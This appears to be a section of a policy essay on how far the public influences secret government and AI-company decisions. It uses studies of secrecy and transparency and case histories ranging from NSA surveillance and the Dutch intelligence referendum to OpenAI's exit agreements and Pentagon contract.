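Secrecy can make people more trusting. In experiments on American foreign policy, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people gave secret information more weight than public information and rated it as higher quality. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports that statements from unnamed officials can increase support for military force, because people take them as a sign that the policy is working. These findings give governments another reason to authorise the "plants" that Pozen describes. They also suggest that an AI company could reassure people by mentioning classified government tests, even if the tests were poor.

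### Transparency and acceptance

Jenny de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* (2013) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. People who thought a decision had been transparent considered the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their impressions depended mostly on cues, such as an outsider's remark that the process was transparent, and the actual degree of transparency had no direct effect on acceptance.

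A government or laboratory that wants acceptance may therefore gain more from a favourable remark by a respected outsider than from publishing its evidence. The independence of outside reviewers matters because the public is likely to rely on what they say.

In earlier experiments on school decisions, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, found that decision-makers could increase acceptance considerably by meeting in private and carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Opening the whole process increased acceptance more than this only when people saw respectful, rational argument. Officials with secrets can often use the private approach, because they can explain a decision in general terms without publishing the evidence.

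The subject of the decision may matter too. De Fine Licht (2014) compared policy areas in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*. According to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), some transparency was always better than none, but full openness didn't necessarily build trust when a decision traded off human life and safety. Many decisions about frontier models involve such trade-offs. People may be upset to see officials discussing how many deaths would be tolerable, even if it would be irresponsible not to.

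None of this research measures public influence. Acceptance may even reduce that influence, because people who are persuaded by a good explanation to accept a decision made in private have less reason to campaign against it. An official could read the research as a guide to avoiding public pressure.

### From an experiment to a secret decision

Experimenters guarantee steps, such as using the public's input, that the public can't count on elsewhere. Huang and colleagues set out to train a model on whatever principles the process produced, so they measured what happens after a developer agrees to use public input. OpenAI's study was closer to an ordinary decision because the company could reject public input and sometimes did, but it had no comparison group to show what OpenAI would have changed anyway.

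Myrick told her respondents about the secret operation, which amounts to setting q, the chance of exposure, at 1. She also told them whether it had succeeded, and her account was true within the story. Outside an experiment, people may have to rely on the same officials to learn that an operation happened and whether it succeeded. With AI, the outcome may be unclear to everyone. If a laboratory withholds a model and no attack follows, nobody can be sure that the model would have caused one.

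Survey ratings also don't show whether people would vote or resign over a decision, and officials may misjudge those ratings or not care about them. Myrick acknowledges that survey experiments can't reveal how individual leaders think or how governments reach high-level decisions.

A made-up example shows how much these missing steps can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people learn of a secret decision in time to object, a 50% chance that their objection then reaches the person in charge, and a 30% chance that it changes her mind. The public would change the decision only 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3). An experiment that delivered the objection directly to her would correctly find a 30% effect, but using that figure to estimate the public's influence would overstate it tenfold.

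A large laboratory could run a more informative experiment on its own decisions. Over a few years, it might review a hundred minor changes to its models, such as new filters or features. It could record what each review team intended to do, then show a public panel's views to half of the teams, chosen at random. If those teams changed their plans more often than the others, the panel probably influenced them. Releases of frontier models are too rare and too different from one another for this method.

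## Case histories of surveillance, intelligence law and dangerous pathogen research

People have learned of secret programmes from leaks, judges, journalists and sometimes the government itself, often many years after the programmes began. The public's influence then depended heavily on how much officials valued the programme and whether a law was about to expire.

### American telephone records

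On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, then an NSA contractor. The order required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. David Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a government agency whose members can read classified files, and he explained to Congress how the programme worked (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). The NSA was collecting nearly all the call records of certain companies and keeping them for five years. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

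Before analysts could search for a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analysts could then look up the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the numbers one step further out. If each phone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 40 + 40² + 40³ = 65,640 numbers.

The law behind the programme, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, was public. It let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to an investigation. Since 2006, the surveillance court had secretly accepted that nearly everybody's phone records were "relevant". USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of domestic calls, but the government wouldn't confirm it and two of the companies named issued denials. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government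 was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he couldn't legally disclose the interpretation. So for seven years people had reason to be suspicious but didn't know the legal argument they needed to challenge.

Medine noted that the surveillance court also issued no opinion explaining why the programme was lawful until August 2013, seven years after it first approved the collection and nearly three months after the leak.

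Formal consultation also began only after the leak. Thirteen senators asked PCLOB for an unclassified report so that the public could have a "long overdue debate". The board held a public workshop in July 2013 and a public hearing in November, alongside its classified briefings. In January 2014 a majority of its five members recommended ending the programme, concluding that Section 215 did not authorise it and that it had shown little value.

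The NSA's director had said in 2013 that its surveillance programmes had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. Medine reported an especially damaging finding, that the board could not identify one case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. An outsider could have objected to the programme on principle, but only somebody with access to the files could have established how little the records had contributed.

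The leak also made it possible to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was monitoring them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, could now point to the published order. Emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015) quotes the appeal judges, who wrote that the ACLU's lawyers "need not speculate" about whether the government had collected their records.

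In May 2015 the Second Circuit (2015) held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's argument about relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", according to The Intercept (2015). But the court did not stop the collection, leaving the question of an injunction to the lower court. It also did not decide whether the programme was constitutional (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015).

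Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to vote on it within weeks of the ruling. The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on 2 June, ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. From then on, phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court order to obtain those connected to a particular suspect. The act also let outside lawyers argue before the surveillance court in important cases.

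PCLOB seems to have influenced President Obama's limits on phone-record searches before it published its report. Obama announced on 17 January 2014 that analysts would look only two steps out from a suspect and would need a judge to approve each starting number. If each phone had 40 contacts, the two-step limit would cut the reach of a search from 65,640 numbers to 1,640. PCLOB published its report, which also recommended two steps, on 23 January. Medine said that the board had already briefed White House staff on 5 December 2013, sent them a near-final draft on 3 January and met the president on 8 January. PCLOB was not the only source of advice, since a separate panel appointed by Obama had proposed in December that the government stop storing the records.

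There is also some evidence that the programme might have ended anyway. The Associated Press reported in March 2015 that NSA officials had considered dropping it before the leak because it cost a lot and produced little. Their proposal hadn't reached the agency's director, and once the programme became public the agency's leaders defended it strongly. The leak seems very likely to have caused the change in the law, because Congress had twice extended Section 215 without restricting the programme while it was secret. It is a little less certain that, without the leak, the NSA would still have been collecting the records a few years later. In the earlier inequality, B was small, and the government could give up the programme without losing much.

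The replacement cost over $100 million in three years, according to PCLOB, and the NSA kept receiving records it had no right to hold. The agency deleted the records it had gathered since 2015 and shut the system down in early 2019. The administration still asked Congress that year to renew the legal authority permanently, but Congress didn't, and the authority expired in March 2020. Technical failure explains the shutdown better than public pressure does, although the stricter rules of 2015 probably made the failures matter more.

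### Why Section 702 survived

Snowden's documents also showed how the NSA used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under this 2008 provision, intelligence agencies can make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those foreigners, and can later search for these messages without a warrant.

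This programme had a much stronger defence than the phone records programme did. PCLOB reported in July 2014 that its core was lawful and that it had produced valuable intelligence. It was also aimed at foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212, according to the privacy company Proton.

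Congress made 56 other changes that year, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). The government's count of FBI searches for Americans' information fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. The article says supporters and critics disagree about what the resulting numbers show. Whether the drop is as large as it looks depends on what officials counted as a search.

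In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that analysts had used to pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, but it approved another year of surveillance. According to the Homeland Security News Wire opinion piece *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the annual search counts would also omit this filtering because the agencies had not logged it as searching.

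The ruling was still secret that autumn. The administration's published timetable gave officials until 13 September to review it for release. They missed that date while asking Congress to renew the programme, and two senators demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which carries a report from WIRED. Rules requiring officials to review the court's rulings for release are one of the main legacies of the Snowden affair, but here they failed when the information would have been most useful to people arguing about the law.

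Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the first lapse since Congress created it. The lapse was only a partial victory for the law's critics. In April, the House had passed an extension that added penalties for misusing searches but didn't require a warrant. The Senate declined to take up the bill on 5 June by a vote of 47 to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) attributes the collapse of the talks to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Many Democrats who had supported the law then withdrew their support.

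Surveillance continued after Section 702 was repealed. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially.

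Supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it before a new Congress sat in January 2027, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), lawmakers hadn't settled that question by 18 November. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. After thirteen years of open debate, the critics had changed many of the general rules and come within one vote of the rule they wanted most, but the agencies were still collecting the messages.

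### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Britain responded to the same leak by writing the disclosed powers into law. Snowden's documents showed that the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ was copying huge amounts of internet traffic from undersea cables. Ministers at first would neither confirm nor deny it. Over the next two years, court cases and official inquiries revealed more. *A Question of Trust* (2015), by David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, called for a new law because existing law was too obscure for people to understand.

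When Theresa May, then home secretary, presented the draft Investigatory Powers Bill to Parliament in November 2015, she disclosed that the security agencies had been collecting British phone records in bulk. They had relied on a vaguely worded section of a 1984 telecommunications act, and most ministers hadn't known. The government made the disclosure because it needed to admit to the power before it could ask Parliament to approve it.

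The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 let the agencies intercept communications, acquire phone records, hack devices and hold large personal datasets, all in bulk. It also introduced a "double lock", under which a judge must approve most warrants after a minister has signed them. During the bill's passage the government published an operational case for the bulk powers, and the Labour opposition obtained an independent review of whether they were necessary. The reviewer largely agreed, but thought the case for bulk hacking was unproven.

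Campaigners got published rules and judicial approval, but they had wanted the bulk collection to end. The government could now say that Parliament had knowingly authorised the collection. This was roughly the second-order publicity that Gutmann and Thompson recommended, and it made the programmes harder to challenge.

The new legislation was partly the result of a deadline. Parliament had rushed through a temporary surveillance law in 2014, after the European Union's top court struck down the rules on storing phone records, and that law was due to expire at the end of 2016. Ministers would have needed new legislation even without Snowden, but they would have had much less reason to admit to secret powers in it. The public therefore did influence the general rule, but it is hard to find a particular operation that the agencies gave up as a result.

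### The Dutch referendum

The Netherlands held a referendum on its Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017, which let the Dutch agencies intercept cable traffic in bulk. The previous law had allowed bulk interception only of radio and satellite signals. Critics called the new act the *sleepwet*, or dragnet law. The act was public, but the agencies' targets and the cables they would tap were secret, so voters had to judge the power without knowing how officials would use it.

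The government had already consulted the public once, on a draft published in 2015 that drew more than 1,100 responses, many of them critical. The version it sent to parliament in 2016 added an independent board to check ministers' approvals before the agencies could act on them. Respondents had asked for this kind of check, but a recent European human rights judgment had also supported it.

Bits of Freedom's *Intermediate results show majority of Dutch citizens votes against intelligence law* (2018) describes the campaign group's opposition to the law from the first draft onwards. After the Senate passed the act in July 2017, five Amsterdam students began collecting requests for a referendum. A satirical television programme took up the cause, and Kiesraad (2017), the Dutch electoral council, estimated that 384,126 of the 417,354 requests were valid, more than the 300,000 required.

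The vote took place on 21 March 2018, the same day as municipal elections, which surely helped turnout. Kiesraad's *Results of the referendum on the Intelligence and Security Services Act* (2018) gives the result.

| | Votes | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 3,317,496 | 49.44% |
| In favour | 3,122,628 | 46.53% |
| Blank | 270,288 | 4.03% |

Turnout was 51.54%, well above the 30% needed for a valid result. Without the blank votes, 51.5% of voters opposed the act.

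The referendum was only advisory. DutchNews' *Referendum ‘no’ vote is major headache for Dutch coalition government* (2018) reports that Mark Rutte, the prime minister, promised to look at the legislation again, as the referendum law required. In April his government announced concessions. Interception would have to be "as targeted as possible". Ministers would decide each year whether the agencies could keep data from bulk interception, up to the existing limit of three years. The agencies would bring forward the assessments they make of foreign partners before sharing data with them, and an independent committee would review the act after two years instead of five.

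The act still took effect on 1 May 2018, with its bulk powers intact. The government first applied some concessions through policy rules, which it could have withdrawn on its own. Parliament wrote the main ones into the act in 2021.

The concessions are unusually good evidence that the public changed a general rule. Both chambers had passed the act months before the vote, and the leader of one coalition party had said the government should ignore a "no". The concessions came about two weeks after the vote, and ministers gave the vote as their reason. A pending lawsuit may have encouraged the ministers, but the judge rejected the campaigners' request to suspend parts of the act. That ruling came in June, after the government had made its offer.

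The concession on targeting also seems to have affected secret decisions. The government later complained that the restrictions, as the independent board applied them, were preventing the agencies from using cable interception effectively. Voters had never heard of these operations, so the complaint is about as close as an outsider is likely to get to evidence that a particular decision changed.

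A temporary act aimed at countries with offensive hacking programmes took effect in July 2024 and relaxed the targeting requirement for exploratory interception. Bert Hubert, a member of the independent board, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the proposal. His resignation attracted attention, but parliament passed the act anyway.

Parliament also repealed the referendum law in July 2018. The coalition had agreed on the repeal in October 2017, and the lower house had voted for it a month before the 2018 referendum. The likelier cause was therefore not the 2018 result but the 2016 referendum, in which Dutch voters rejected a European Union agreement with Ukraine and embarrassed the government. Because of the repeal, voters couldn't call a referendum on the 2024 act.

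### Canada's national security consultation

Canada's government consulted the public before drafting its national security law. In September 2016 it published a discussion paper and an online questionnaire. By mid-December it had received 58,933 questionnaire responses and nearly 18,000 emails, as well as comments at public meetings. The main subject was the Anti-terrorism Act of 2015, which had let the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) disrupt threats as well as investigate them and had made it easier for departments to share information about people.

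The government's summary, *What We Learned* (2017), reported that most participants preferred protecting rights to giving the agencies more power and wanted stronger independent oversight. Respondents had chosen to take part, and campaign groups had encouraged their supporters to respond, so we can't infer from the responses what Canadians in general thought.

On 3 November 2016, while the questionnaire was still open, the Federal Court published a ruling that CSIS had illegally kept data about people who posed no threat. The judge criticised the agency for failing to tell the court about the programme. People who filled in the questionnaire in September had answered its privacy questions without knowing about the programme, one of the most relevant examples.

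The National Security Act, 2017, which became law in June 2019, created a single agency to review all federal national security work. It also created an intelligence commissioner, who must approve certain ministerial decisions before they take effect. The act narrowed a criminal offence that had threatened free speech and set clearer limits on how CSIS could disrupt threats.

CSIS kept its disruption powers, however, and the act gave it a legal way to hold datasets about people who weren't suspects, though some of these datasets needed the new commissioner's approval. As in Britain, exposure of an unlawful practice led to a regulated version of it. The act also let Canada's signals-intelligence agency carry out offensive cyber operations, which had hardly come up in the consultation.

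The governing Liberal Party had promised stronger oversight and changes to the 2015 law in its election campaign, a year before the consultation began, so the 59,000 respondents do not deserve credit for the act's main reforms. The consultation gave ministers evidence of support for a policy they already had.

The consultation may have had more effect on what the act left out. Respondents to the discussion paper strongly opposed letting police get basic details about internet subscribers without a warrant, and the act didn't include such a power. This passes the checks on timing and, roughly, on the stated reason. But Canada's Supreme Court had ruled in 2014 that people could reasonably expect this information to stay private, so the power was already legally risky. In June 2025 a later Liberal government introduced a bill that would have let police demand some subscriber information without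 a warrant, which suggests the consultation had postponed the proposal without settling the argument.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biologists sometimes alter a virus to learn how it might cause a pandemic. The results could help other scientists prepare for one, but somebody could also use them to start one, and the altered virus could escape from the laboratory. Unlike surveillance, this work usually takes place at universities, and most of it isn't classified. The secrecy has mainly concerned how officials decide which experiments to fund.

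By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with US funding, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, read the unpublished papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government could ask the journals to withhold those details but could not require it, because the research was unclassified.

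The recommendation caused an international argument. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they extended to about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu scientists and health officials, who favoured publishing the papers in full. In March the advisory board changed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

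The board's reasons included clearer explanations in the revised papers and the value of the results for monitoring bird flu. It had also heard a confidential briefing from intelligence officials, which outsiders couldn't assess. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal, and granted it in April. Both papers appeared in full that year.

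Public alarm probably encouraged the researchers to pause, and the US government issued its first policy on reviewing such work the same week the board reversed itself. But a few experts and officials decided whether to publish, and most of the outsiders who influenced them were other scientists.

The next change followed several accidents. In summer 2014, staff at a US government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, another accidentally sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In July, a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic viruses until somebody had properly assessed the risks. In October, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous.

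The pause changed particular decisions by stopping projects that already had funding, although officials later exempted some of them. The White House cited the recent accidents as a reason. The scientists' statement was well timed and asked for something very similar to the pause, but the accidents would have put pressure on the government without it. The statement and the accidents probably made each other harder to ignore.

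The review that followed is one of the best examples of open debate about a dangerous technology. Over roughly a year and a half, the advisory board and the National Academies held public meetings, and the government published a risk assessment of over a thousand pages and a separate ethical analysis. Scientists did most of the talking, but anyone could comment. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process for the riskiest experiments, with published criteria, and lifted the pause.

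The department then applied those public criteria in secret. In February 2019 Jocelyn Kaiser reported in *Science* that a government panel had approved new bird flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018. The department had not announced the approvals. It wouldn't name the panel's members or publish their reviews, which it said contained confidential information about the research and about competition for grants.

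Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two critics of the experiments, objected in the Washington Post that outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel had weighed the risks properly. Their complaint was hard to answer because years of public debate had produced a rule that an experiment's benefits must justify its risks, but only insiders could see how the panel had applied it. The advisory board held a public meeting in January 2020 about how much of the process to reveal. The report in *Science* brought attention and disclosure, but it didn't change the decision it had exposed, and the projects went ahead.

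The review of dangerous pathogen research is a closer parallel to the review of frontier AI models than the surveillance cases are. In both fields, outside experts can discuss the general danger, but companies or universities hold the details and the government evaluates individual cases out of public view. The pathogen panel at least had published criteria, unlike the NSA.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, many more people cared about dangerous pathogen research, partly because of the unresolved argument over whether the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The advisory board recommended broader and more open oversight in 2023, and the White House asked for public comments that autumn. In May 2024, the White House published a policy that covered many more pathogens and gave universities a year to prepare.

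The 2024 policy was never fully put into practice. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for a public source of information about the affected projects, as long as this didn't compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property. In July the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies. The White House missed its deadline for the new policy.

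Trump issued his order without a comment period, and it changed more specific decisions than years of meetings had, at least since the 2014 pause. Anger about the pandemic, a change of president and congressional investigations are much more plausible causes of the order than any formal submission. People who wanted tighter controls could reasonably be pleased, but they also lost a detailed policy that experts had spent years preparing and got a vaguely defined suspension in its place.

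### What case histories leave out

All of these secrets came out eventually, and some had lasted a very long time.

| Secret | Began | Became public | How people learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American telephone records | 2001 | 2013 | Leak |
| British bulk phone records | About 1998 | 2015 | Minister's statement |
| Canadian data on people who posed no threat | 2006 | 2016 | Court ruling |
| Approval of two bird flu projects | 2018 | 2019 | Press report |

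Anyone writing on these subjects in 2012 would have known little or nothing about the first three programmes, and would probably have concluded that the rules were working better than they were. There is no reason to think today's list is complete.

Relying on known cases distorts the picture, though it is hard to say in which direction. Leakers and journalists look for wrongdoing, so lawful and useful programmes are less likely to become famous, and the known cases may make secret government look worse than it is. They probably also make the public look more powerful than it is. If a government has ten questionable programmes, three become public and it reforms two of those, a historian will see reform in two of the three known cases, even though the public changed only two programmes out of ten.

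Changes that agencies made quietly are also missing from these case histories. If the NSA had dropped its phone records programme in early 2013, as some of its staff wanted, there would have been no scandal and perhaps no public record of the decision.

Congress let the phone records programme continue each time Section 215 came up for renewal before the leak, and ended it the first time afterwards. Section 215 had expiry dates throughout, so they can't explain the change by themselves. Causes are harder to separate in the pathogen cases, because accidents, open letters and the pandemic happened at the same time or close together.

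A new document may overturn even a careful judgement. The Associated Press reported the NSA's doubts almost two years after Snowden's leak, and anyone who had already explained the end of the programme would have had to reconsider. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling could likewise require changes to accounts of the 2024 reforms once people can read it.

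## Case histories of AI companies under public pressure

AI companies have sometimes yielded to public pressure within days, while the governments in the surveillance cases took years. These fast concessions changed the wording of contracts with departing employees or with the Pentagon. OpenAI stopped training its best models and decided not to release one, apparently mainly because of trouble in its own tests.

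### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company. They couldn't even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to her report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars. This was close to a deep secret in Pozen's sense, because the agreement silenced the outsiders most likely to know about it.

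On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Four days later Vox published leaked company papers. According to Business Insider, they included incorporation documents that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. These documents gave the company almost unlimited power to claw back equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* adds that other senior executives had signed papers with similar threats. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but the documents made his explanation much harder to believe.

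OpenAI backed down the next day. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and that it would not enforce their promises not to criticise it, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also dropped the promise from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI released most former staff from the promise, except those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

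The order of events suggests that the leak mattered, and OpenAI apologised for "only changing this language now". There were other influences. Altman said that staff had been revising the paperwork for about a month, and an employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", so OpenAI's own lawyers may have wanted to drop it. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a leader of the company's long-term safety team, was also publicly complaining that safety had taken second place to products. Without the leak, OpenAI might still have quietly fixed the form for future leavers, but it seems much less likely that it would have written to everybody who had already signed.

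This change to a general rule made other secrets a little less safe. The chance of exposure (q in the earlier inequality) rises when former employees can criticise a company without risking their savings. The former employees here still had to protect the company's trade secrets.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Defense Department. Early in 2026 the department wanted to use their models on classified networks. Anthropic insisted that its contract ban mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and strike targets without human oversight, while the department wanted to allow every lawful use. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), the department offered a compromise, but Anthropic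 thought the wording would let officials set the limits aside at will.

On Tuesday 24 February the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a New York Times report that Altman contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, the next day, and that OpenAI and the Pentagon had a framework within 24 hours. On Thursday night Altman told staff in a memo that he would seek limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Briefly's *OpenAI is opening the door to government spying* quotes a journalist who obtained the memo.

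On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that threatened its business with military contractors. A few hours later Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

On Saturday OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three "red lines" and quoted two paragraphs from the contract. The red lines ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract itself allowed "all lawful purposes", and on surveillance it barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information".

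Critics quickly found a gap in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, because American agencies can lawfully buy people's location records and browsing histories from data brokers, and an AI model can combine these into a detailed account of someone's life. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explained this problem in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) and warned that the Pentagon could change the policies cited in the contract. OpenAI had said that the contract fixed the cited laws and policies as they stood, but the published paragraphs give a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

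Customers and employees objected at the same time. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. Townhall (2026) reported that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that he didn't think the deal was worth it.

On Monday 2 March Altman announced a contract amendment that barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to carry out surveillance of Americans at home. The amendment also banned tracking people with "commercially acquired" personal data, the gap the critics had identified. He also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

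The new wording was better but still left room for argument. Officials could deny that a particular use was intentional. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, suggested that they might read "surveillance" as narrowly as the surveillance statutes do, which would exclude analysing purchased data. They might also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following someone over time, so that a single question about who had visited a particular mosque would be allowed. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the change as a significant improvement to the surveillance terms but pointed out that it didn't address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

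Altman's amendment does well on the three checks. It came three days after the deal and addressed a specific complaint. He gave public concern as the reason, saying on X that there had been "so much focus" on surveillance, and admitted to employees that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios reported that Altman had approached Michael to rework the terms, so the change doesn't appear to have been the Pentagon's idea. Anthropic had asked for similar protection in its own talks, so OpenAI may have known about the gap before the critics did. If it did, it was apparently willing to announce the deal anyway, which makes public pressure a more likely cause of the amendment.

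It is harder to say whose pressure mattered most. The Standard mentions a report that some 700,000 people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, but doesn't give its source. If the number is right and each paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost $14 million a month. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $8.3 million a month, and the department had committed only about $2 million of that, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. So the boycott may have cost OpenAI more than the contract could bring in. But some customers probably returned, and the company may have hoped for larger military contracts later. Losing researchers could have cost it much more than losing either the subscribers or the contract.

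The Pentagon also gave up little by making the concession, since its officials said they had never intended to spy on Americans. It kept what it had fought Anthropic over, including the right to all other lawful uses. Public pressure changed a paragraph of the contract, and the classified deployment went ahead.

Some employees were not satisfied. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned in March because she disagreed with the deal, according to 72news.ru's *Бывший министр армии США стал советником в OpenAI* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, as a senior adviser on national security. Kalinowski's resignation drew attention to the deal, but the company's military work kept growing.

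Anthropic kept to its limits despite losing government business. A federal judge overturned the supply-chain designation in August. In October, Anthropic was asking another court for a full rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Supportive customers may have made the company's position easier to hold, but it had taken that position before they showed their support.

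### What outsiders can verify about the contract

OpenAI published the new clause, but outsiders can't confirm that it is in the signed contract. On 3 March Axios reported that the parties had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language that week, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's public statements.

Independent analysts and some OpenAI staff proposed that independent lawyers read the full contract and report to concerned employees. This was reasonable, since it could have settled the question without publishing anything sensitive.

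In September The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents by suing under FOIA. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract. The amendment allowed OpenAI to place engineers with military units and included a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. The documents on xAI and Google had no such section. This fits OpenAI's claim that it negotiated extra safeguards, but outsiders cannot judge how strong they are.

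The documents also created a new dispute over one version of the contract, which described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon said this was a draft and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) explains that this was hard to check because the reporters had asked only for final contracts and none of the papers they received carried a draft label. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. He promised the correct document but gave no date.

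OpenAI's denial may well be true, since companies often reject wording a customer proposes. But a requester who had won the release of hundreds of pages still couldn't tell which version of a contract was in force.

OpenAI also told The Intercept that its "signed agreement" reflected its three red lines. This is the closest thing to confirmation, but the statement didn't mention the March wording on purchased data. On 8 July OpenAI had published national security principles with the same three bans, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The principles turned a promise about one contract into a public rule for all OpenAI's defence work, but still only insiders could check whether the company followed it.

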